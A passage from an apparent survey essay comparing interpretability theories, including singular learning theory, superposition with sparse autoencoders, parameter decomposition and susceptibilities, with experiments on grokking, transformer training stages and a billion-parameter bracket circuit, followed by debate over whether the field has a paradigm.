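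Other theories also predict plateaus followed by sudden drops. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes "saddle-to-saddle" dynamics, in which a deep linear network learns different parts of the input-output relationship at different speeds. Similar patterns occur in other networks, which also tend to learn simple functions before complex ones. So the plateaus and the order of learning don't favour singular learning theory over this explanation. The calculated values of $\lambda$ are a more distinctive contribution of singular learning theory.

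### A mouse looking for cheese

The same prediction did well in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott and colleagues extended the free energy formula to this setting by replacing the loss with regret, the gap between the agent's expected reward and the best possible one. They predicted from the formula that sudden drops in regret would come with rises in $\lambda$.

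The agent was a mouse that had to reach a piece of cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. The cheese was often in the top-left corner but sometimes elsewhere. The mouse typically went through three phases during training. At first it moved up or left at random, regardless of where the cheese was. Then it headed reliably for the top-left corner, taking the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, it learned to go directly to the cheese.

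Across 25 networks, the average estimate of $\lambda$ was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third. Elliott and colleagues identified the phases from the mouse's moves, not from the $\lambda$ curve, so the comparison did not guarantee a rise between phases. The networks also differed in design and task from the toy model of superposition, which helps answer question 5.

But the prediction was only that $\lambda$ would rise, so it is weak on question 2. Elliott and colleagues also ran this comparison at the settings that most often produced two transitions. At some other settings, the mouse skipped the middle phase. Their theory allows for such differences but doesn't yet predict how many training steps each phase lasts.

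In every run, $\lambda$ also fell gradually during the last phase, although the mouse's behaviour hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues think that training was moving towards simpler ways of representing the same policy. This agrees with the free energy formula, which favours a lower $\lambda$ when regret is equal. So a change in $\lambda$ need not mean that the mouse has learned a new skill.

### Grokking

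Grokking is a sudden improvement on new examples long after a network has learned its training examples. Cullen and colleagues explain it as a move from a memorising solution to a generalising one with a lower $\lambda$. If this explanation is right, $\lambda$ must fall during grokking, whereas it rose in the toy model and the mouse experiment.

This isn't necessarily a contradiction. If both solutions have almost no training loss, only the complexity term is left, and the formula favours the lower $\lambda$. But if theorists decided which direction to expect only after seeing the curve, they could explain either result, as Adler could explain both the drowning and the rescue. They can avoid this by checking beforehand whether the training loss still has room to fall.

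Cullen and colleagues trained networks on modular addition with $p = 53$ from 100 random starts. They estimated $\lambda$ using only training data, yet its average rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples improved. $\lambda$ may therefore be a useful sign that a network is about to generalise.

However, the total curvature of the loss (the sum of its second derivatives in every direction) is a simpler measure and gave nearly the same warning. It also peaked before the improvement and then fell. The two measures diverged only after grokking, when $\lambda$ kept falling and the curvature rose. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the network was becoming simpler overall but more sensitive along the directions it still used. This divergence supports their view that $\lambda$ measures something besides curvature, but the two measures behaved too similarly during the transition to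 favor $\lambda$.

Their formulas also don't imply that $\lambda$ should fall. For $p = 53$ and 1,024 neurons, the memorisation formula gives at most $pK/2 = 27{,}136$, compared with 80,896 for the generalising solution. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the memorisation formula treats the incoming weights as frozen and counts only the outgoing ones. Predicting a fall in $\lambda$ would require values for both solutions that count the same weights. So far, the fall has only been measured, and it is consistent with the explanation.

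Lau and colleagues found some related evidence in an image classifier. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with different learning rates, batch sizes and amounts of momentum, which carries part of each training step over into the next. Settings that improved accuracy on new images also lowered $\lambda$, even though the training loss was close to zero in most cases. This matches the expected link between $\lambda$ and generalisation, but the experiment compared training methods rather than tracking a sudden change within one network.

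### How long until the jump?

The free energy formula doesn't give training time, so Lakkapragada borrowed the Arrhenius law from chemistry. Under this law, the waiting time for a reaction grows exponentially with the energy barrier that molecules must cross. Lakkapragada proposed that the time to grok similarly depends exponentially on the change in free energy between memorising and generalising.

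Of 500 networks trained on modular addition, 168 grokked by the end of training. Among these, Lakkapragada reports that the slope between the change in free energy and the waiting time before grokking was in the expected direction, but the change in free energy explained little of the variation in waiting times. The analysis left out the other 332 networks. Some of them might have grokked later, so the sample may have excluded the longest waits.

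The rule did worse in the toy model of superposition. With 60 networks, the slope had the opposite sign, and it changed sign again when Lakkapragada used a cruder method to detect the transitions. He called this experiment inconclusive.

The poor results may be due to the analogy itself. The Arrhenius law depends on the height of the barrier, but Lakkapragada measured the difference between the starting point and the end point. A high barrier can delay a transition however low the end point is. Lakkapragada lists estimating the barrier as future work. Singular learning theory doesn't imply that ordinary training follows the Arrhenius law, so the results count more against the analogy than against the theory.

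### Stages in language models

Researchers have no formula for $\lambda$ in a language model and no list of the solutions that training might pass through. They have mostly measured $\lambda$ first and looked for an explanation afterwards.

Hoogland and others estimated $\lambda$ throughout the training of small transformers in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024). They divided training into stages at the points where the $\lambda$ curve levels off or changes direction, then looked for changes in the models that coincided with these stages. The language model first learned to predict from pairs of neighbouring tokens, then from longer common phrases. It then formed an induction circuit, which helps a model continue a phrase it has seen earlier in the text. For example, after reading "Osaka Castle" once, the model can predict "Castle" the next time it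 sees "Osaka".

Most of the stages coincided with a change of this kind. But the theory had not predicted how many stages there would be or what the model would learn in each. Even without the theory, someone could guess that a model will learn pairs of tokens before longer phrases, because pairs are simpler. The induction circuit is a better match, because other researchers had already described it, so Hoogland and others knew specifically what to look for. A useful null baseline would be to place the stage boundaries at random times and count how many still coincide with some change in the model.

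Even a correctly identified transition doesn't show which part of the network is responsible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* points out that a sudden change in a model's overall performance can result from gradual changes in all its components. Researchers can narrow down the location with refined learning coefficients, such as the weight-restricted version described earlier.

In *38.2*, a podcast interview with Hoogland, Filan (2024) says the refined coefficient helped find a new circuit in language models. In a small transformer with two layers of attention heads, the heads' coefficients developed differently as the heads took on different roles. The researchers also estimated the coefficients on different kinds of text to infer what each head specialised in. This led them to a circuit for multigrams, which are common patterns of several tokens that may have other tokens between them.

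The discovery is probably the best argument for using $\lambda$ in interpretability, but it is a success for exploration in Steinle's sense, because the theory didn't predict a multigram circuit. The researchers used the measurements to decide where to look, then had to study the heads' behaviour to find out what they did. Theorists would have a real prediction if they used the refined coefficient to identify which heads in an unfamiliar model were about to form a circuit, then removed those heads to check.

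### A stress test

An online stress test from 2026 examined the stronger claim that movement in $\lambda$ shows when a circuit is forming. It looked for a jump in effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the weight matrix uses, in the toy model of superposition. In a typical successful run, the effective rank stayed near 1.81 and then jumped to 2.

Only about a quarter of 20 networks with identical settings but different random starts showed this pattern clearly. In those networks, $\lambda$ was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run, which are a sensible control. But the features had emerged much earlier, around step 700, so $\lambda$ was tracking the later change in rank.

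The experimenter then made the features less sparse, so that the network stored only two of them and had no superposition. The rank never jumped, but $\lambda$ drifted about three times as much as at the original sparsity. The experimenter concluded that $\lambda$ is useful for confirming a transition that other measures have found, but unreliable as a circuit detector on its own.

I think this conclusion is right, although the sizes of the two drifts aren't strictly comparable, because changing the sparsity changes the data and therefore the loss. The result is also consistent with the free energy formula, since a network that learns two features without superposition still becomes more accurate, and its $\lambda$ can rise as it does so. But we can't infer from a change in $\lambda$ that a new circuit has formed.

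### A known circuit in a billion-parameter model

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) compared measurements related to $\lambda$ with a circuit that they had identified independently. They studied how Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, closes nested brackets. For instance, after "( [", the next closing bracket has to be "]".

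They first removed parts of the model and observed the effects, and assigned roles to 26 of its 144 attention heads and other components. To check the result, they removed the directions that seemed to keep track of open brackets. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random sets of the same size left it at around 60%. They then took measurements at all 154 checkpoints that the model's developers had saved during training.

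The usual sampler was unsuitable at this scale. With standard settings, it moved each weight by several times the weight's typical size and changed the model's predictions, so it was no longer sampling near the trained network. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to keep the sampler nearby, that pull almost entirely determined the result. This casts doubt on whether standard estimates measure $\lambda$ in large language models, even though they work in deep linear networks.

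Ji and colleagues therefore kept their samples within a region where the model's predictions hardly changed. Inside it, the estimate depended almost entirely on curvature. A direction with curvature $\mu$ contributes

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{s\mu}{1+s\mu},$$

where $s$ is a setting that combines the strength of the loss with the size of the region. A steep direction adds nearly one half and a flat one adds almost nothing, so the estimate roughly counts the steep directions. Corrections for more complicated shapes typically came to only 0.03% of the total.

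This count depends on $s$. It grew about sixteenfold as $s$ rose from 10,000 to a million, because there was no clear gap between steep and flat directions. It would have levelled off if the measurement had reached the limit that defines $\lambda$. Changes in the count over training may still be informative if researchers keep $s$ fixed, but they can't substitute the count for $\lambda$ in the free energy formula.

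Ji and colleagues tested whether these measurements showed which components mattered. They measured a component's importance by how much the model's predictions changed when they removed it. Changes in a component's total curvature had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its importance. But the correlation was still 0.50 when they replaced the component's importance with the median for all components, so most of it came from a trend across the whole model.

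The count of steep directions was more specific to each component. Its changes had a correlation of 0.40 with changes in the component's own importance and 0.13 with the model-wide median. However, the count tracked importance mainly outside the bracket circuit, where the correlation was 0.47, compared with 0.09 for components inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component can become more important by acting more strongly along directions it already uses, without adding new ones.

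Measuring one component at a time can also miss work that components share. The eight attention heads in the first layer can partly replace one another, so removing them all has a much larger effect than the individual removals suggest. Changes in the heads' summed curvature correlated with the sum of the individual effects (0.71) but not with the effect of removing all eight together (0.03). Ji and colleagues both observed this limitation and derived it from their theory.

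Surprisingly, the estimate from the sampler that moved too far had a correlation of 0.46 with the growth of the model's information about the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket. None of the local measurements tracked this growth. The estimate may therefore be a useful indicator even where it doesn't measure $\lambda$, but singular learning theory would not then explain why it works.

These results come from one model and one artificial task. At the end of training, ranking the components by estimates of $\lambda$ from a more careful sampler gave an order similar to ranking them by the effect of removing them, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text, where nobody had identified the circuit. In 2026, other researchers applied related methods to language models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a reward model with 9 billion. According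 to Ji and colleagues, those studies had no independently identified mechanism to compare with the estimates.

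## What has each theory given to interpretability methods?

Superposition and the linear representation hypothesis led researchers to develop sparse autoencoders, interest in how networks compute led to parameter decomposition, and singular learning theory led to susceptibilities. A method's success or failure is evidence about its theory only if the theory implies when the method should work.

### What a sparse autoencoder assumes

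A sparse autoencoder computes a strength $z_j$ for each direction $d_j$ in its dictionary, usually from one weighted sum of the activations $x$, a bias and a ReLU. It then rebuilds the activations as $\hat{x} = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots$, plus a constant. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard training objective, which is to minimise the average of

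$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction and relies on the linear representation hypothesis. The second term penalises using many directions at once, which assumes that features are sparse. Superposition justifies giving the dictionary more directions than the layer has dimensions, and linear accessibility justifies reading each strength from a single weighted sum.

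Other choices don't follow from either theory. The autoencoder gives every feature one direction, although some features, such as days of the week, may need two. Researchers also have to choose the dictionary's size, typically 16, 32 or 64 times the width of the layer. Most importantly, neither theory implies that the dictionary with the lowest loss contains the features the network uses.

The penalty can favor a dictionary that lacks some of the true features. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions $a$ and $d$ of length 1, and every text about a dog is also about an animal. A dog text has the activations $a + d$, for which a dictionary with the two true directions incurs a penalty of $2\lambda$. A dictionary with $a$ and the combined direction $(a+d)/\sqrt{2}$ rebuilds the same activations perfectly, but its penalty is only about $1.41\lambda$. In this failure, known as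 absorption, the "animal" direction is active for cats and horses but not for dogs.

The same arithmetic favors feature splitting. A dictionary with enough spare capacity can replace its "dog" feature with features for "poodle", "terrier" and so on, each of which includes the "dog" direction. Both failures can therefore occur in a network that fits the two theories perfectly.

### Tests against known features and random directions

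Korznikov and colleagues tested autoencoders on artificial activations built to fit superposition theory. They assigned 3,200 features random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave the autoencoders the correct dictionary size and average number of active features.

When all features were equally common, three of four designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations but recovered almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, found only three of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of directions for every input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as is probably true of language, all four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK then recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all of them common ones.

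Korznikov and colleagues argue that realistic data would only be harder, but their artificial layer is harder than a real one in one respect, because its active features are more crowded. By the earlier estimate, 20 active features in 100 dimensions disturb a linear reading by about $\sqrt{20/100} \approx 0.45$, when a present feature has a strength of about 1. For 160 active features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the estimate is 0.26. Crowding can't be the whole explanation, though, since TopK succeeded in the same artificial layer.

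In Gemma-2-2B itself nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained autoencoders with partly random ones. Some had directions or detection weights frozen at random values. In others, the directions could move during training but had to stay within a cosine of 0.8 of a random starting direction. These are the main scores they report:

| Evaluation | Trained | Partly random |
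|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic labels | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising a concept from one direction | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The labels are a particularly weak test because, as Shi and colleagues point out, people can describe a direction well even if the network doesn't use it.

However, keeping directions near random ones still left these autoencoders plenty of room to learn. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a cosine of 0.6 with any feature perpendicular to that starting direction, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Autoencoders with completely frozen directions did clearly worse, explaining 58% of the variance and scoring between 0.57 and 0.62 on editing.

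The results still show that quite different dictionaries can score almost equally well. That makes it less surprising that the features an autoencoder learns vary with its random start. Korznikov and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

The failures on artificial data count against the method, because that data was built with superposition. Splitting in a real network is harder to interpret, because it could come from the training objective or from features that are curves or surfaces, which a dictionary can only cover with many separate directions. The comparison with random directions doesn't refute superposition either, but it weakens the support for it, because readable directions and good reconstructions are no longer strong evidence that the network stores those features. As with Shukla's steering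 test, researchers need to check the dictionary before they can attribute a failure to the theory.

### Splitting the weights

An autoencoder describes what a layer stores, but not how the weights compute it. In 2025, Braun and colleagues proposed splitting the weights themselves into components that meet three demands:

- **Faithful:** the components add up to the network's original weights.
- **Minimal:** the network needs only a few of them on any one input.
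- **Simple:** each component contains as little machinery as possible, for example by affecting few layers.

The first requirement rules out components that describe a different network, the second rules out arbitrary splits, and the third prevents the whole network from counting as a single component.

Their method used gradients to estimate which components mattered for an input, then trained the top few to reproduce the network's output alone. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) kept the three requirements but replaced this procedure with removing components at random, wholly or partly, and checking the output.

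In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) made the check stricter. They split each weight matrix into pieces that each read one direction and write one direction, and allowed more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns so the pieces could represent overlapping features. A second network predicts which pieces are necessary for each token. An adversarial search then looks for the combination of pieces predicted to be unnecessary whose removal does the most damage, and training reduces that damage. Suppose one piece adds 3 to a word's score and another subtracts 3. Removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score by 3, so the method has to count both as necessary.

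They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights, which appears to be the largest model decomposed this way. An earlier attempt covered one layer of GPT-2 small. The new decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces in total and about 205 on an average token. Several pieces had recognisable functions. Removing one of them reduced attention to recent tokens in several attention heads at once, a pattern that studying heads one by one could miss. The researchers also manually edited part of the model's handling of emotions.

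The decomposition is far from exact. With only the necessary pieces switched on, the loss rose from 2.71 to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. The original model had reached such losses after only 8–12% of its training. The decomposition also broke down when the adversarial search ran for longer, with the divergence from the original model's predictions rising from 0.83 after 20 steps to 25 after 160. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is necessarily desirable, but the breakdown shows that the "unnecessary" pieces still matter in some combinations.

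The method did better on feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues reasoned that if it split one piece into many narrow copies, switching the copies back on together would make the output too large, so training should prevent this. When they varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. They ran the same test on transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate a layer's computation instead of rebuilding its activations. There, the number of directions in use grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary size, from 4,000 to 32,000.

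### Small changes to the data

Susceptibilities measure how part of a network would respond if the training data changed slightly. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, derive them for the idealised Bayesian learner. Giving one example slightly more weight makes weight settings that predict it badly less probable. For a small change, the effect on the average of any quantity $\phi$ is proportional to a covariance, which researchers can estimate without retraining:

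$$\chi = -\mathrm{Cov}[\phi,\ \ell - L].$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on the example and $L$ is the average loss. To study an attention head, Baker and colleagues let $\phi$ be the rise in average loss when only that head's weights change. They estimate the covariance by sampling weights near the trained ones, which is also how researchers estimate the local learning coefficient.

Suppose three sampled settings of a head raise the average loss by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and raise the loss on "Castle" after "Osaka" by 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The difference $\ell - L$ then rises by 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Its covariance with the average loss is about 0.013, so the susceptibility is about −0.013. The negative sign suggests that the head helps to predict "Castle", because changes that damage the head raise the loss on this prediction more than they raise the average loss.

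In a language model with 3 million weights, Baker and colleagues used susceptibilities to separate the induction circuit from heads that handle common phrases. One pattern accounted for 95% of the variation among heads in the first layer and 99% in the second, so the differences between circuits lay in the small remainder. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) followed susceptibilities through training and found a previously unknown structure for counting spaces and similar tokens. Development looked similar from different random starts, but this comparison is coarser than matching individual autoencoder directions.

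*Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in Pythia-14M and found 510 clusters. Asterisks used for multiplication and for formatting fell into different clusters, so the clusters depend on more than the token itself. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) matched a feature from sparse autoencoders trained on a larger model, Pythia-70M.

Gordon and colleagues warn against reading too much into this figure. A large dictionary has many chances to produce a match, so the figure should be compared with the match rate for random groups of tokens. Even a match rate well above chance might show only that both methods pick up patterns in the text, such as closing brackets, not that either has found the network's own units.

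Influence functions estimate how a training example affects some result, such as the loss on a test question. The classical formula divides by the curvature of the loss in each direction, which is impossible where the curvature is zero. Researchers usually add a small constant to the curvature, but the estimate can then depend on the constant. For a curvature of 0.0001, the division multiplies by 10,000 without the constant and by about 99 with a constant of 0.01. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) instead uses the covariance between the training example's loss and the test loss over sampled weights. The leading term of this covariance matches the classical formula with the added constant, and further terms account for more complicated shapes in the loss.

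### Did theorists know when the methods would work?

Singular learning theory has the best example of a forecast. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) ran the susceptibility calculation backwards to find which changes to the data should produce a chosen change in the network. They calculated which tokens to give more weight so that the induction circuit would form earlier, and it did. Giving those tokens less weight delayed or prevented the circuit. In a bracket-matching task that two algorithms could solve, they changed how often networks learned each one by raising the learning coefficient of the unwanted algorithm.

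These forecasts gave the direction of the change and rest on the hypothesis that ordinary training favours the same solutions as a Bayesian learner. The theory also gave some warning of failure, since Ji and colleagues used it to derive why measuring heads one at a time misses work the heads share. But it didn't predict the model size at which the sampler would become unreliable. Gordon and colleagues found fewer clusters in larger models (between 241 and 358) and list harder sampling as one possible cause.

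Superposition theory gave a reason to try sparse autoencoders, but it did not predict when they would recover the right features. Theorists could have used the interference estimate to warn that crowded layers would be difficult. They could also have done the "animal" and "dog" calculation in advance, since it needs only the training objective. But neither would have distinguished TopK from the three designs that failed.

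Work on computation in superposition has mainly supplied hard cases for parameter decomposition. In one construction, 64 small circuits share layers 21 neurons wide, and the weights of eight circuits can add up to a single piece that reads one direction and writes one direction. Requiring few pieces does not favor separating these circuits. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this problem in practice, where some pieces did two unrelated jobs, and added a penalty on pieces that are active too often. However, their correct prediction about feature splitting came from the method's training rule, not from any theorem about computing with shared neurons.

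### Useful methods and true theories

The experiments by Korznikov and colleagues show that a theory's truth and the usefulness of its methods don't always go together. The theory was true of the artificial data, but most of the autoencoders failed on it. In Gemma, completely random directions allowed a fair amount of precise editing, even though they were almost certainly not the network's features. Similarly, parameter decomposition doesn't depend on the 50-neuron network that Braun and colleagues used as a test case, and that network probably doesn't compute in superposition.

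Two methods based on different theories can also solve the same problem. A reward model scores answers to train a language model, and many reward models favour long, heavily formatted answers. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) used susceptibilities to reweight the training data of a 9-billion-parameter reward model. They aimed to improve its accuracy when the better answer has the plainer style, at the expense of accuracy when it has the richer style. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% in the first case and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% in the second, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

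SteerRM, which uses sparse autoencoders and needs no retraining, improved accuracy on the same plain-style cases by up to 13.2 percentage points, though in different models. The similar gains show that both methods are useful, but they don't favour either singular learning theory or superposition.

The reweighting also worked on models with 2 billion and 27 billion weights without a new calculation. Wang and colleagues suggest that it reflects something about the data and not just the 9-billion-weight model. Reusing it saves computation, but the transfer makes the method's success weaker evidence for the theory's account of that model's weights. It would be more informative to compare the method with a reweighting based only on the difference in length between the two answers, which requires no singular learning theory.

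## Do the theories compete, and does interpretability need one of them as its anchor?

Methods based on superposition and on singular learning theory can solve the same problem partly because the two theories are about different things. Superposition is about how a trained network stores features, while singular learning theory is about which weights a learner settles on. Someone can accept either theory without the other, or accept both.

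### How the claims depend on one another

Superposition assumes that the features concerned are represented linearly, as directions. If a layer of 100 neurons distinguished 300 features by magnitude, as the onion networks do with positions in a list, it would hold more features than dimensions, but not in superposition. Linear representation doesn't imply superposition, which also requires more features than dimensions. For example, a layer of 100 neurons can store 60 features linearly, at right angles to one another, without superposition.

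Computation in superposition adds a claim about the weights. A network could squeeze 300 features through a narrow layer and then unpack them before calculating anything, which would be superposition in storage only. These are some of the possibilities for a layer of 100 neurons:

| What the layer does | Linear format | Superposition | Computation in superposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishes 300 features by magnitude | No | No | No |
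| Stores 60 features at right angles | Yes | No | No |
| Stores 300 features that later layers unpack before use | Yes | Yes | No |
| Computes 300 new features from shared inputs and stores them in overlapping directions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the linear format failed for some features, both superposition claims about those features would therefore be false. A failure further down the table undermines fewer claims, which is why the reinterpretation of the 50-neuron network left the evidence for superposition in storage unchanged.

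Singular learning theory could be true of a network in any of these rows. Its free energy formula doesn't refer to features, so it would still describe a Bayesian learner even if every network used onion codes. And features could still be overlapping directions even if ordinary training had nothing in common with Bayesian learning.

### Where they could conflict

Independent theories can still give different answers to the same question once researchers add assumptions. Elhage and colleagues calculated which arrangement of features has the lowest loss and expected training to find it. The free energy formula also accounts for complexity. In the toy model with six features and two dimensions, the hexagon has the lower loss, but at 500 examples the formula gives odds of about 65 to one for the pentagon, if we ignore the terms it omits. The two approaches predict the same arrangement once there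 are enough examples, but with less data they give different answers about which features the network represents.

A deeper disagreement could arise over the units of analysis. Researchers who use sparse autoencoders look for directions in the activations, while those who use susceptibilities group tokens by how parts of the network respond to small changes in the data. Suppose a layer has separate directions for "poodle" and "terrier", but every small change to the weights that harms predictions about poodles harms predictions about terriers equally. An autoencoder could then find two features while susceptibilities give one cluster. Gordon and colleagues found matching autoencoder features for only about half of their clusters, although the clusters and features came from different models.

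Both descriptions could be right for different purposes. Directions might be better for predicting the effects of editing the activations, and clusters for predicting the effects of editing the training data. Researchers could test them against each other by using each to predict the same result, such as how much further training on texts about poodles will change the model's predictions about terriers.

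### Does the field already have a paradigm?

According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), people often call the field "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. For Kuhn, a paradigm is a shared set of concepts, methods and standards for what counts as a contribution. Researchers solve puzzles within it until unsolved anomalies pile up and cause a crisis, which can end with a new paradigm.

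Sharkey (2025), in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, argues that interpretability has always had a paradigm, inherited from computational neuroscience and from connectionism, the older study of networks of simple units as models of the mind. Those fields already had the idea that networks superpose representations linearly, and they already used similar methods. In 1959, Hubel and Wiesel looked for the inputs that most excited a neuron, as interpretability researchers do now, and switching off part of a network resembles cooling part of a brain. Interpretability also inherited its standards from these fields. For example, neuroscientists reported a neuron for Jennifer Aniston in 2005, and interpretability researchers reported one for Donald Trump in 2021.

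Sharkey sees two waves within this paradigm. In the first, from about 2012 to 2021, researchers showed that networks contain interpretable structure, but polysemantic neurons were the anomaly they couldn't explain. The second began in 2022 with "Toy Models of Superposition", and researchers soon adopted sparse autoencoders. He thinks this wave entered a crisis in 2025. Researchers still had no satisfactory definition of a feature and couldn't explain why features have the geometry they do. Dictionaries split and absorbed features, and results on practical tasks were mixed.

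Sharkey proposes parameter decomposition, which splits the weights instead of the activations. Mechanisms would be the basic units, and a feature would be a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. If the network applies one mechanism to all seven days of the week, that could be the reason to group them, and nobody would have to decide how many directions a "day" feature may have. Sharkey also expected the method to avoid feature splitting, because its components must add up to the original weights. Bushnaq and colleagues later confirmed this in a test on a small language model.

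Sharkey's team develops the method, and he says it isn't yet a third wave. Some of the anomalies he cites may be explainable without one. Prieto and colleagues have since used word co-occurrence to explain part of the geometry of features, while still treating features as units. The requirement that components add up to the original weights also doesn't guarantee that researchers understand the whole network, since they could meet it with a few components they understand and one large component they don't.

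Other researchers have replied that interpretability lacks a good paradigm, which is all that many people mean by "pre-paradigmatic". Sharkey partly agrees, since he considers computational neuroscience a slow-moving field and thinks it unfortunate that interpretability inherited its ideas. The resemblance between the two fields may also be superficial, because nearly every experimental science disables parts to see what breaks. One reader replaced "parameter" with "activation" in Sharkey's case for parameter decomposition and found that it read much the same, so switching from activations to parameters may be too small a change to count as a new paradigm.

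Whether researchers see a crisis also depends partly on temperament. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary on a song that mocks interpretability methods, compares the field with post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. Post-training researchers also faced reports that apparent breakthroughs came from contaminated data, but carried on without declaring a crisis.

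Much of this dispute is about the word "paradigm", and Sharkey himself doubts that settling it would change what researchers should do. But the choice between features and mechanisms determines whether researchers decompose activations or weights.

### A physics of learning

In April 2026, Jamie Simon, Daniel Kunin and colleagues argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the theory to expect is none of the four candidates. They call it "learning mechanics". It would describe how training moves a network through the space of possible weights, much as mechanics describes how forces move objects. They set out seven requirements:

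1. It should be fundamental, so that any temporary assumption about weights or performance eventually follows from a description of training.
2. It should be mathematical and make unambiguous quantitative statements.
3. It should be predictive, and simple, repeatable measurements should confirm each major step.
4. It should be comprehensive, covering training, hidden representations and final weights in one picture, though not in every detail.
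5. It should be intuitive and make deep learning less mysterious.
6. It should be useful, for example by reducing trial and error in training and by supporting work on AI safety.
7. It should be humble about where it stops working.

The fourth requirement is the hardest for the four candidates to meet, because each covers only part of it. To meet it, a theorist would have to combine at least two of them, as Chen and colleagues did when they calculated learning coefficients for pentagons and hexagons.

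Simon and colleagues regard singular learning theory as an attempt at the same goal with different tools, and they hope the two communities will borrow from each other. They don't treat it as having already reached that goal. They also list predicting scaling-law exponents as an open problem, because no existing framework does it reliably across realistic settings. Liu and colleagues' exponent for width is a partial success by that standard.

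Their best practical example concerns the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. With ordinary methods, the best learning rate changes as a network gets wider. A scheme called μP, which Greg Yang derived by studying networks of infinite width, rescales the settings so the best rate stays nearly constant. Engineers can then tune the rate on a small model and reuse it on a large one.

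Learning mechanics would not replace interpretability. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology. Mathematics alone is unlikely to supply meanings such as "cat" or "dog", because nobody can write down a formula for distinguishing cats from dogs by their pixels, which is why people train networks to do it.

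But theorists could examine the assumptions that interpretability researchers often leave unstated. The paper lists four: that features are directions, that features and circuits are located in particular parts of a network, that each matters on only a few inputs, and that complex computations are built from simpler modules. A theory of training might show when each assumption should hold or fail. For example, theorists might derive how scarce neurons must be before a network uses an onion code instead of directions. Nobody has done this yet, so the proposal is still a research programme.

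### A sceptical review

Soon afterwards, Lawrence Chan, an AI safety researcher who posts on LessWrong as LawrenceC, published a critical reply, *Quick Paper Review* (2026). He complains that theorists have mainly used learning mechanics to "retrodict" known facts. He grants that μP is an exception, but adds that people can also find such rules by experiment or from a simple toy model. He also says engineers have told him that this kind of academic theory doesn't help them with large language models. Learning mechanics also isn't meant to explain which algorithm a particular network has learned.

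In the discussion below the review, Chan suggests that toy models of superposition have arguably been more productive than all the rest of deep learning theory. They led to sparse autoencoders, which at least one leading AI company uses in production. He notes that this work used much simpler mathematics, and that the productive part didn't come from the work on computation in superposition.

This seems fair as a history of methods, but it is weaker as a reason for choosing a theory, because sparse autoencoders can be useful even when they don't find a network's true features. The proofs about computation in superposition also have a different purpose, which is to show what a layer of a given size could compute. A limit of that kind can be correct for years before anyone uses it to build a tool.

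A few days later, Chan partly retracted his criticism in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*. He had been thinking of an older way of taking networks to infinite width, in which the distance each weight moves during training is inversely proportional to the square root of the width. A weight in a layer of 10,000 neurons then moves only a tenth as far as one in a layer of 100. In the limit the network learns no new features, so such a theory has little to offer people who study learned features.

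Mean-field theory takes the infinite-width limit differently, so the weights still change during training and the network learns features. Chan came to see that Yang's μP built on years of earlier mean-field research, though he had treated it as the work of one brilliant person. He concluded that this tradition had made cumulative progress and falsifiable predictions that came true in practice. He still thinks a full theory of why networks generalise and which features they learn is far from established.

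Chan used to suggest computation in superposition or singular learning theory to mathematically minded newcomers, but now suggests they start with mean-field theory and Yang's work. *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, an earlier series of posts, concluded nearly the opposite, that a useful theory will probably build on singular learning theory.

### Working without an anchor

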